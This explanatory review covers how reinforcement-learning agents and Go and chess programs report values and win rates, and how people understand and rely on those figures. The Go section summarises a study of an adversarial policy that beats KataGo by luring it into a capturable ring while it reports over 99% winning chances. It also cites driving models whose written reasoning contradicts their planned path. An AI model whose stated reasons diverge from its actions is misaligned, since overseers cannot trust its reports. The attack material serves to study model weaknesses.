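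Some agents instead pick a random action on a fixed share of steps and take the highest-valued action on the rest. The software can record which steps were random and leave the values out of the explanations for those steps.

### Critics that only train the actor

In an actor-critic agent, the critic helps train the actor, but the trained actor chooses actions without using the critic's output. An engineer can delete that output and every action stays the same. The agent therefore can't be said to act "because" of the critic's value estimates in the same sense as an agent that chooses actions by looking up its Q-values.

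Even a value estimate produced by the acting network may play no part in the choice. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes an agent that picks an optimisation algorithm and how long to run it. Its critic is a separate network, but the actor network has an additional output that estimates each action's *advantage*, which is the action's expected return minus the value of the state. The agent evaluates that output only when it updates its policy, so it doesn't use the estimates when it acts, even though they would seem ideal for a contrastive explanation.

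The critic does partly explain how the actor developed. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a separate critic tends to push the actor's updates in a direction that makes the critic's own learning easier, which affects the experiences the agent collects. Removing the critic before training would therefore produce a different agent. But the number on the robot's screen comes from the final critic, not from the earlier estimates that shaped the actor.

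Separate actor and critic networks also learn to represent different things. Garcin and colleagues measured this with an actor-critic method called PPO on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Compared with the representation in a shared network, the separate critic's representation held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor's held 20% less. The actor's representation held 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's held 48% less.

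In an actor-critic agent, the critic's value estimate can depend on things that don't affect the actor's choice. For example, a robot inspecting parts on an assembly line only needs to know whether a part is defective to accept or reject it. The value of the situation also depends on how many parts are still to come, so an explanation drawn from the critic could include the length of the queue, even though it is irrelevant to the decision.

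However, information about value rose in both networks, by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic, so an actor might compute something like a value internally and act on it. Only a test on the actor could show that it does. If so, an explanation in terms of value would be broadly correct, although the critic's number might still differ from the actor's.

### Explaining the value and explaining the action

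In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcome, such as value estimates. Earlier work had often mixed these up. For each of the three, they use *Shapley values* from game theory to calculate how much every feature of the situation contributes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

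The simplest example is a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the car turns right. Suppose the car uses only the arrow and turns at random when it can't see the arrow. Learning the direction then raises the probability of a right turn from 50% to 100%, whether or not the car knows the distance, so direction gets a score of 0.5 for behaviour and distance gets 0. Both get 0 for the outcome, because the left turn leads to the destination by an equally long route.

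The scores for the prediction are different again. The expected return is 8 at this junction and 9 at the next, where the sign points left and gives 2 miles. The return at this junction is 0.5 below the average of 8.5, and the method assigns −0.25 to direction and −0.25 to distance. An explanation of the value estimate would therefore attribute half of the difference to distance, which has no effect on the car's choice.

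In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B. The agent has guessed AA and learned that one letter is right. This clue contributes positively to the agent's next guess but negatively to the predicted return, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

State values can also leave out the reason for a move entirely. Beechey and colleagues consider a noughts-and-crosses agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent and has to block a line. Every game ends in a draw, so the state value is always 0 and no square contributes anything to it. Q-values would do better here, since blocking leads to a draw and every other move leads to a loss, but a critic that estimates only state values doesn't provide them.

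The method can credit a feature that the agent didn't use. An explainer generally doesn't know how the car would act if part of the sign were hidden, so Beechey and colleagues fill in the hidden part from the situations the car normally meets. In those situations, a distance of 10 miles always comes with a right arrow, so distance gets a score of 0.25 for behaviour, the same as direction, even if the car only follows arrows. Mixing directions and distances freely would correctly give distance a score of 0, but it requires running the policy on signs that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Their preferred scores therefore measure how well a feature predicts the action, which can differ from how much it influences the action.

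These examples are relevant to value reports because they show that the reasons for a value can differ from the reasons for an action. They don't test whether a particular agent acts on its reported values, since nobody changes a value to see what the agent does.

### Values that describe another policy

The Q-values given earlier for the three-square corridor assume perfect play after the first move. If an agent instead always steps back after its first move, it leaves by the exit, so both moves from the second square are worth 0 for that agent instead of 0.90 and 0.73. Explaining its behaviour with the earlier Q-values would give false reasons and forecasts.

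However, whether values accurately describe a policy is a separate question from whether they drive its choices. Q-learning's values describe an agent that has stopped exploring. An agent that is still exploring uses them to choose most of its moves, even though they wrongly forecast its success. By contrast, the predictors that Ruggeri and colleagues train for a finished policy forecast what it will do but have no influence on it.

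Similar problems arise with *surrogates*, readable models, often decision trees, that imitate an opaque agent. Saulières counts 34 papers that explain policies this way and 54 in which the policy itself has a readable form. A readable policy picks actions by the same rule a person reads, but a surrogate can imitate the agent inaccurately or produce the same actions by a different rule.

If the data come from another policy, weighting each recorded action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one can partly correct for this. An action that the old policy took 50% of the time and the new one takes 90% of the time gets a weight of 1.8. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) tried this in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* when training networks to estimate Shapley values, which require too much computation to calculate exactly in large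 tasks. In a version of Mastermind with 53 states, the weights reduced the error, but fresh data from the new policy gave better results.

The explanation networks were also trained while the agent was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, errors jumped when the agent suddenly improved, because the explanation still described the old policy. With ten or more, errors stayed fairly low. An explanation that was once accurate may therefore be out of date if the agent has kept learning.

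### Changing the reported number

The direct way to test whether a reported value drives the choice is to change that value and see whether the action changes, as in the charging-dock example. The table shows what should happen if an engineer swaps the reported values of 0.744 and 0.621 after training.

| How the agent chooses | Source of the reported values | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-value | The same Q-values | It always takes the other action |
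| Softmax, τ = 0.25 | The same Q-values | It takes the first action 38% of the time instead of 62% |
| Highest Q-value | Learned success values | None |
| Separate actor | Critic | None |

If the agent chooses by softmax, one trial can't show whether the swap had an effect, but a hundred choices before it and a hundred after would usually be enough. A stricter test checks whether the action changes at the right point. An agent that takes the highest value should keep its choice if the value of 0.744 falls by 0.12 and switch if it falls by 0.13. The engineer also has to change the reported number itself, because altering layers that the actor and critic share could change the action and make the critic seem to influence the choice when it doesn't.

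Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal version of this test for driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. For the last step of the reasoning, the condition is

P(action | reason set to z′, scene) = P(action | z′)

"Set to" means an experimenter overwrites the reason. If the model wrote "keep lane" and the experimenter changes it to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn. The right-hand side omits the scene because the camera image must not be able to restore the original plan by another route. An agent that looks up Q-values meets this condition because, once its values are fixed, nothing else about the state affects its choice.

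Foutter and colleagues consider this test generally impractical as a training goal, and they mostly use a weaker one, in which a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges whether the scene, the written reasoning, the stated manoeuvre and the planned path are consistent. Every faithful model would pass, but so could a model that chooses its path independently of its reasoning and writes an explanation to match.

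Many models failed even this weaker test. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model that had learned from annotated examples was fully consistent 28% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only an accurate path raised full consistency to 43%, but the planned path still contradicted the stated manoeuvre in about a quarter of cases. Adding a reward for consistency raised full consistency to 61%, and the average path error grew by about 4%.

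The researchers then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images and checked whether the reasoning and the path both responded, and for the same reason. They did in 7.6% of scenes (five) for the model trained for consistency and about 4.6% (three) for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. These counts are too small to show a real difference. In one scene, the model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up.

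Changing the scene also gives weaker evidence than changing the reason itself. If a cyclist appears and the model both mentions the cyclist and brakes, the image may have caused the two separately. None of the reasons in this study were value estimates, so it supplies a definition and a test but no evidence about value reports. Bush and colleagues came closer to the direct test in their Sokoban experiment, where they changed an agent's internal plan and its moves changed accordingly. However, that experiment tested plans rather than value estimates.

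### Changing the action

One can also change what the agent does and see how that affects its reward. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to every action of a trained agent and record the states, actions and total reward of each episode. They then train a much simpler model, in which a single summary of the states and actions determines the reward, to respond to the shifts as the full system does. Because the shifts are random, the effects the researchers find are causal and not just correlations in the agent's usual behaviour.

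The method found faults in two agents that swing a pendulum upright. One did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The other needed more torque in the negative direction late in the episode. Recordings confirmed that it let the pendulum tip over and then swung it through another full turn. For a robot arm playing table tennis, the model showed that swinging forward too early lowered the reward and that balls far out to the side or close to the net were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

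These results explain why a policy succeeds or fails, but not why it chose its actions, and Kekić and colleagues did not examine any value estimates. But one could apply their random shifts to the reported values and measure how the agent's choice of action changes. For a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.25, adding 0.1 to one action's Q-value should multiply the odds of that action by about 1.5. For an agent whose critic was used only in training, the same shift to the critic's output should not change the odds.

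## Studies of how people understand and rate these explanations

Someone who reads "I went left because left gives an 85% chance of success" usually can't check the formula behind the percentage or find out how the robot chose. Only studies with people can show how they understand and judge such an explanation. The main study of success percentages asked participants how useful the percentages were. Other studies tested whether people could work out an agent's priorities or predict its next move, but most used other kinds of explanation.

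### The 2022 survey

Cruz and colleagues ran an early trial with a single user and a real robot. In 2022, they recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They excluded about a fifth, who had finished in less than five minutes and so had probably not taken enough care, leaving 183 participants.

Each participant saw four scenarios: a robot crossing an island divided into squares, a simulated robot walking through rooms to a table, a robot arm sorting objects by colour, and a real humanoid robot repeating the room task on video. Every scenario included two moves, one followed by a plain question and the other by a contrastive one. For each move, the survey randomly gave the participant an explanation with either a Q-value or a percentage. For example, some people read that the simulated robot moved right because the move "has a Q-value of 0.621", while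 others read that it moved right because the move had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Participants rated each explanation from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful).

Participants also rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 10. Cruz and colleagues counted those who answered 0 to 2 as non-experts and those who answered 8 to 10 as experts.

| Group | Format | All explanations | Plain | Contrastive |
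|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | Q-value | 1.94 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| 84 non-experts | Percentage | 7.56 | 7.25 | 7.88 |
| 22 experts | Q-value | 7.33 | 7.41 | 7.26 |
| 22 experts | Percentage | 8.36 | 8.58 | 8.15 |

The significance tests compared each explanation's average rating with 5, the average expected from random answers. They show that people liked the percentages and disliked the Q-values, but they didn't compare the two directly. The non-experts' gap of 5.6 points is so large that a direct test would almost certainly have confirmed it. The experts' gap of one point is less certain because it comes from only 22 people, who each gave several ratings.

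Cruz and colleagues also write that non-experts' ratings varied less for percentages, but the standard deviation they report for this group is higher for percentages (2.80) than for Q-values (2.49).

It is also unclear whether non-experts really prefer contrastive explanations, because the plain and contrastive explanations were about different moves. On the island, the plain explanation gave a 65.6% chance of success, while the contrastive one compared 73.6% with 0%. The contrastive explanation may have seemed more useful because of its numbers.

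The Q-value was also a weak baseline, because it means nothing to most non-experts. A fairer alternative would have been "I expect to score 0.62 out of a possible 1". A group given made-up percentages would also have been a useful comparison. If participants had rated those as highly as the real ones, the ratings would have reflected the format rather than the information.

Nobody told the participants whether the percentages were true, and some didn't match the published formula. The real robot's figure for going left was about two percentage points too high. The error was larger for the robot arm, where a perfect run earns 3. The formula converts a Q-value of 0.237 to 44.9%, but participants read 55.1%. The formula subtracts 55.1% from 100% to get 44.9%, so someone may have reported the subtracted amount instead of the result.

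The real robot's explanation has a more serious problem because it justified going left by comparing 95.8% with 89.7% for going right, although the two routes are mirror images and a well-trained robot should do equally well on both. Even so, it was one of the two explanations, out of eight, that people rated most clearly above the midpoint for usefulness.

The survey shows that non-experts find percentages much more useful than unexplained Q-values, but not that they understood the robot better or could predict what it would do. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that participants only watched the tasks, and leave trust and tests of comprehension to later work.

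### Working out an agent's priorities

A stricter test is to train agents with known priorities and ask people to identify those priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) did this with reward decomposition, which keeps a separate Q-value for each kind of reward. One agent drove a car on a highway and earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Others played *Pacman* with different preferences for pills and ghosts.

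Participants saw a *policy summary*, a small selection of moments from an agent's runs. Half the groups saw randomly sampled moments, and the other half saw moments when the choice of action mattered because the agent's Q-values differed most between actions. Within each half, one group watched short videos, and the other saw still images with bars showing the parts of the Q-value. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent gave more weight, or that it weighted them equally, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

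After screening, 127 people remained in the highway study and 159 in the *Pacman* study. The bars improved accuracy in both. Choosing important moments helped only in *Pacman*, and only in the groups without bars. For the highway agent that preferred speed to changing lanes by 8 points to 5, the results were:

| Moments shown | Videos only | Images with reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled | 18% | 44% |
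| Important | 26% | 55% |

The bars suited this task because the tallest bar was often the answer. Reading a priority off a chart is also easier than forecasting behaviour, and these bars may have been poor forecasts. Septon and colleagues updated each part of the Q-value separately, as in the Hybrid Reward Architecture. Juozapaitis and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the parts then describe different futures, and the agent may not follow any of them. People can therefore learn an agent's priorities correctly from values that predict the future incorrectly.

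An explanation can also show what would have happened after a different action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) applies this idea to the highway task. The software forces the car to take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy again for seven steps, and plays the result alongside what the car actually did. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants each saw three kinds, all except the plain summary.

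| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The percentages show how often participants correctly identified which of two rewards the agent gave more weight to. Amitai and colleagues describe each method as better than guessing. That can be right only if there was a third answer, such as "no preference", because guessing between two would score 50%. Their comparison of the methods doesn't depend on this. Combining the bars with the videos clearly worked best, perhaps because the bars show why the agent prefers an action and the videos show what happens after it.

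Participants in the second study always tried the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but it did equally well in the first study, where practice played no part. More than half of the people who tried all three methods still ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked the videos alone first. One participant called the combination too confusing.

Septon and colleagues also found that bars improved accuracy without making people more confident or satisfied than good videos did. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap between ratings and understanding in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, each with a different goal, to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify the agent's goal from each of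 four kinds of explanation, with four questions for each kind.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that affect the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

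With a description of the next action, people did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. They felt they understood the description almost as well as the video, though the video was nearly twice as effective.

The summary of expected rewards comes from temporal reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value by future step. Its overall accuracy of 34.9% overstates how much people learned from it. They recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because only that agent expected negative rewards, but accuracy averaged about 30% for the other three goals. When people were "very confident" about an answer based on this summary, they were right only 35.5% of the time. The wording may have caused some of the difficulty, since several participants told Towers and colleagues that the survey or the explanations confused them.

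These results weaken the 2022 survey as evidence for using success percentages in explanations. People could give a usefulness rating of 7.56 whether they understood the explanations well or not at all.

### Predicting the next move

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, a 2019 study by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, tested how well people could describe an agent's decision-making and predict its actions. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects, and participants predicted which one before seeing its choice. They saw the choice with reward bars, *saliency maps* (which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the values), both, or neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the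 researchers scored their descriptions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than everyone who didn't see them. The benefit of saliency maps was less certain.

The explanations didn't reliably help people predict the agent's moves, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At one decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, because the agent's choice depended on its own health, which the saliency maps would have highlighted. At three other decisions, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. Some people with both said they had tried to take everything into account, whereas people without explanations used simpler rules that happened to work. The group with both ran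 out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

The reward bars did help some people find a real fault. The agent's value estimates included large penalties for harming allies, even when it was attacking enemies and would almost never harm an ally. It had learned with SARSA, so its values still reflected the random attacks it had made while exploring. Only eight participants pointed out the fault, and all of them had seen reward bars. The bars could expose the error because they were faithful to the agent's values, whereas a single percentage for each action would have hidden it.

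Explanations did improve prediction in a study by Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They train an additional network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward or penalty. If a user asks why a robot went down instead of up, the software compares the two routes and might answer that going up leads close to some stairs. People who received these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who received other standard types, one of which used Q-values. They also rated the explanations as more understandable, useful and accurate.

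The influence values are not forecasts, however. The network for the stairs learns from

U(s, a) = |penalty for falling| + γ · max U(s′, a′)

so it treats a fall as a reward and assumes that the agent goes looking for one. A high value means that the stairs are close, even if the agent is very unlikely to fall. That information can help people predict a detour, but turning it into a "chance of falling" would be wrong.

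### Reliance on a stated chance of success

People can also use a success percentage to judge how far to rely on a robot. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested how people use such figures, with real data on robots doing 16 household tasks. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. The study presented some of the information as the robot's estimate, such as a 20% chance of completing the task. These estimates were actually measured success rates, so they were accurate.

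Participants were more comfortable with a robot and trusted it more when its stated success rate was higher, as designers of such figures intend. Seeing an estimate also improved their predictions of whether the robot would succeed, to 61.9% correct. But the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Sheidlower and colleagues also note that when participants were most confident of success, the average stated rate was only about 76%, so participants may have expected more than the figure justified.

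In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested the effect of making a robot's confidence reports random. They asked 155 people to get a simulated robot past craters to a goal, either by steering it or by letting it drive itself. Before some of the tasks, the robot reported its confidence in one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good". The grade was random for some participants, while for others it was based on the rewards the robot had earned in 100 simulated runs of the task.

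Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none, although they also gave up on more tasks. People steered more when the reported confidence was low and less when it was high. They tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate. Their stated trust in the robot hardly changed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises experiments with a similar result, in which supervisors of a simulated delivery robot completed more deliveries when they had informed reports and trusted the robot only slightly more.

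Even modest overconfidence in an AI system can mislead people. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI system. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average stated confidence | Wrongly followed the AI | Wrongly rejected its advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
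|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | not compared | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 41% | not compared | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident system noticed the problem. They followed its advice more often than people with the correct figures did, but their stated trust was not significantly higher. A percentage that is too high can therefore make people rely on a system too much without significantly raising the trust they report. The error here was only 10 points on average, and the logarithmic transformation can produce errors several times as large.

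In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was over- or underconfident and gave feedback on its performance. About three-quarters then recognised that its confidence was wrong, and people followed the overconfident system's wrong advice less often. But they also came to distrust its predictions, which were as good as before, and rejected too much correct advice. Overall, they did no better than people who had not been warned.

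Accurate figures are more promising. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an image classifier with a separately learned confidence score that tracked its accuracy well. The score raised trust by 34% in one round of experiments and 52% in another, and people were less likely to rely on the system too much or too little. Other kinds of explanation don't necessarily help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI system's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation didn't improve accuracy further (48.8%), but it made people more confident.

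People can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI system's answer was right. They saw only the system's stated confidence, and after each judgement they learned whether the answer was right. With an overconfident system, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgements to 87% in the last ten, as high as with a system whose confidence was not shifted up or down. Another group had a system that was more often wrong when it was more confident. That group reached only 69%, and 44% of its members never learned to use the figures.

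With such feedback, users could probably learn to correct the logarithmic transformation's percentages as long as these still rise with the true chance of success. Correcting them is much harder where a short, risky route gets a higher percentage than a long, safe one. Contrastive explanations add another difficulty because someone who watches a robot go left never finds out how often going right would have worked, whereas Li and Steyvers gave feedback on every figure.

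## Go and chess programs that report their winning chances

Go and chess players have long used programs that show a winning percentage next to the board. These percentages need much less conversion than those of the simulated robots because the programs learn from the results of games. People have also tested them harder than any other value-based reports, in some cases by training other programs to make them fail.

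### The result as the reward

KataGo is an open-source program for Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. It learns by playing against itself. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a neural network with one output that suggests moves and another that predicts who will win. For every stored position, training reduces the penalty

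−ln(probability given to the actual result)

A 99% forecast receives a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. If players win 70% of the games that reach a certain kind of position, a 70% forecast has the lowest average penalty, so training pushes the forecasts towards calibration in self-play. The output resembles a learned success value, but it is trained on the game's final result rather than on the estimate for the next position.

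The programs do not discount the result, so a win after 300 moves counts as much as one after 100. Programs modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero often express the value, V, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In Go, the second player usually gets 7.5 extra points, which rules out a tie. The earlier conversion for rewards of 1 and −1 therefore applies, and a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

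Many chess games are drawn, so a single value can't give the chance of winning. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that Lc0 used to count a draw as half a win, which made its value an expected score. Since July 2019, its networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In one example, these are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, which give an expected score of 0.557. A position with an 11.4% chance of winning, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no risk of losing has the same expected score.

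LCZero illustrates the difference with two drawn games against Stockfish, another chess program. In one, Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50 and gave both sides good winning chances. In the other, it predicted a draw from early on. An expected score near one half would have hidden this contrast.

An undiscounted value also doesn't show how soon the game will end. In April 2020, Lc0's developers added an output that predicts how many moves are left. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) specifies that it counts *plies*, which are single moves by either player. Users can read the chance of winning and the remaining length of the game separately. KataGo has a looser equivalent, a estimate with no specific unit of how much meaningful play remains. This estimate is low when the winner is already clear or soon will be.

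### What tree search adds

The percentage on the screen usually comes from a search as well as the network. KataGo uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass, or *visit*, starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √(visits to all moves) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of all positions examined so far after that move, P(c) is the probability the network gives the move, and N(c) is the move's number of visits. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high probability and few visits. At the end of the path, the program adds a new position, evaluates it with the network, and includes the result in the average for every move along the path.

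KataGo's documentation lists two figures, a win rate after search and a raw win rate from the network alone. In its example, Black starts with two extra stones and it is White's turn. After 500 visits, KataGo gives Black an 86.7% chance of winning. White's best move received 495 of the visits and also leaves Black at 86.7%, while three other moves received one or two visits each and leave Black at about 94%. If every visit counts equally, the network's raw win rate for Black must have been about 88%.

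The reported winning chance is an average, so it can lag behind the latest search results. Suppose 1,000 visits to a move average 90%, and the next 100 all reach a strong reply that cuts the chance to 10%. The move's reported chance is still 83%. More visits lower it further, so two users with the same network can see different percentages for the same position if one runs a longer search.

The values largely determine which moves KataGo's search explores and therefore which move it plays. They combine the win rate and the expected score into one utility, so KataGo may prefer a move because it wins by more points. KataGo can also play without search, taking its moves directly from the network's suggestions. The win rate then does not affect the choice, as in an actor-critic agent whose critic is used only in training.

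### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which commentators called brilliant. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) records that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and resigned after 180 moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well and realised its mistake only on move 87. He then clarified that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87", as WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes him. The estimate therefore dropped four AlphaGo turns after the mistake on move 79.

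One loss after a 70% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was bad. The delay is more informative because the mistake was already on the board. Even so, this is one game, and 70% is lower than the winning chances KataGo later reported in games it lost.

### Points, pawns and probabilities

A winning percentage is least useful when one side is far ahead. A Go player who leads by 40 points can waste 10 of them and still have a more than 99% chance of winning, so the percentage barely distinguishes a good move from a bad one. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which uses KataGo to build test positions, therefore compares moves by score.

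KataGo reports two scores. The *score lead* is the number of points one would have to take from the leader to make the game even. The second score is the average final score in self-play. The documentation recommends the score lead over this average because KataGo doesn't always try to win by as much as possible. In the example with two extra stones, the score lead is 8.2 points and the average is 10.5, both in Black's favour.

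Stockfish started from the other end. It traditionally scored chess positions in pawns, with +1.00 meaning an advantage worth one pawn, and its developers later added a conversion into probabilities. In internal units, the conversion is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))

where v is the score, a is the score that gives a 50% chance, and b determines how quickly the chance rises. The chance of losing follows from the same formula with −v in place of v, and the rest is the chance of a draw. Both a and b depend on how many pieces are left.

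Stockfish now displays its internal score v divided by a, so +1.00, which used to mean an extra pawn, means a 50% chance of winning. The developers' update of September 2026, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), gives a ≈ 304 and b ≈ 61 for a typical middlegame. With these values, +0.50 means about an 8% chance of winning and +1.50 means about 92%. At 0.00, the chance of a draw is 98.7%.

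Like the logarithmic transformation, this formula converts an existing score into a chance of success, but Stockfish's developers fit its constants to game results. For the 2026 update, they used 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games. The new fit changed a displayed score of +0.78 to +1.00 without affecting how Stockfish plays, which shows that the conversion has to be refitted as the program changes.

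The developers also compared the first version's win probabilities with the results of a few million games, and they matched "rather closely", especially between 5% and 95%, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020). This is better evidence than exists for most of the robots' percentages, but the developers had fitted the formula to those same games. The match is also an average over all positions with the same score at the same stage of the game, so the probabilities can still be far off for particular types of position.

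### Against which opponent?

A chance of winning depends on who is playing. KataGo's network learns from games between copies of itself, so a reported 90% means KataGo would win about 90% of the time from that position against itself. Players this strong seldom lose a lead, so even small leads look decisive. KataGo's developer, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, warns that the meaning of a win rate depends heavily on the network. He gives the example of ELF, a Go program from Facebook, whose reported win rate jumps to 95% after a small mistake in the opening. If two amateurs were playing from that position, either could still win.

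KataGo has a setting for unequal opponents that makes it evaluate the position as if one side had up to eight times as much search as the other. This is useful in games where the weaker player starts with extra stones.

Stockfish's probabilities also assume an equal opponent. The 2026 fit used only games between versions of Stockfish rated within about 5 points of each other on a variant of Elo, the usual rating scale in chess. An earlier fit, Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, used only games in which each player had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Beginners don't play like Stockfish, so a beginner at +1.00 doesn't have a 50% chance of beating another beginner.

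Lc0 lets users correct for this. Lc0's developers (2023) report that strong recent networks put the chance of a draw from the starting position at about 58%. Since version 0.30, users can enter both players' ratings, and the program adjusts the win, draw and loss probabilities to the players' accuracy and the rating gap between them. The developers caution that the search stays just as strong, so it still finds tactics that the players would miss.

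Lc0's training games include deliberate blunders, a form of exploration, so that the program trains on more varied positions. These blunders affect the results that the network learns to predict. SARSA had the same problem, since its values described a robot that was still exploring. Lc0's developers correct for the blunders when they process the training games.

### Above 99% in lost games

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

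The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily.

In these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. In a few games it swung wildly before settling on a predicted loss. The attacker's forecasts changed more slowly and were less extreme.

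One game shows how long such a report can be wrong. KataGo's reported chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, which was reasonable because the attacker had opened badly. The attacker started to surround the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any point until move 189, after which the position was lost. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move.

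KataGo's reported winning chance was wrong about the game but faithful to its values, since it was exactly the percentage that the network and search had computed. The report was also close to the real reason for KataGo's play, because defending a doomed group gains nothing in a search that already values the group as safe. Wang and colleagues traced the error to the ring. They broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone, without changing the best move or the fate of any group, and many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards completely differently.

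Rings of this kind are rare in normal games. KataGo could therefore be well calibrated over millions of ordinary games, winning 99 of every 100 in which it reports a 99% chance, and still lose nearly every game against this attacker, which seeks out the exceptions.

Rare patterns can also cause large errors without anyone deliberately searching for such errors. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem from a book in which Black must save a group by first letting White capture some stones. A network wrongly favored White in two consecutive positions of the solution, valuing the first at 0.99 for White and the second at −0.61 for Black on the scale from −1 to 1. The researchers suspect that the pattern was too uncommon in the training data.

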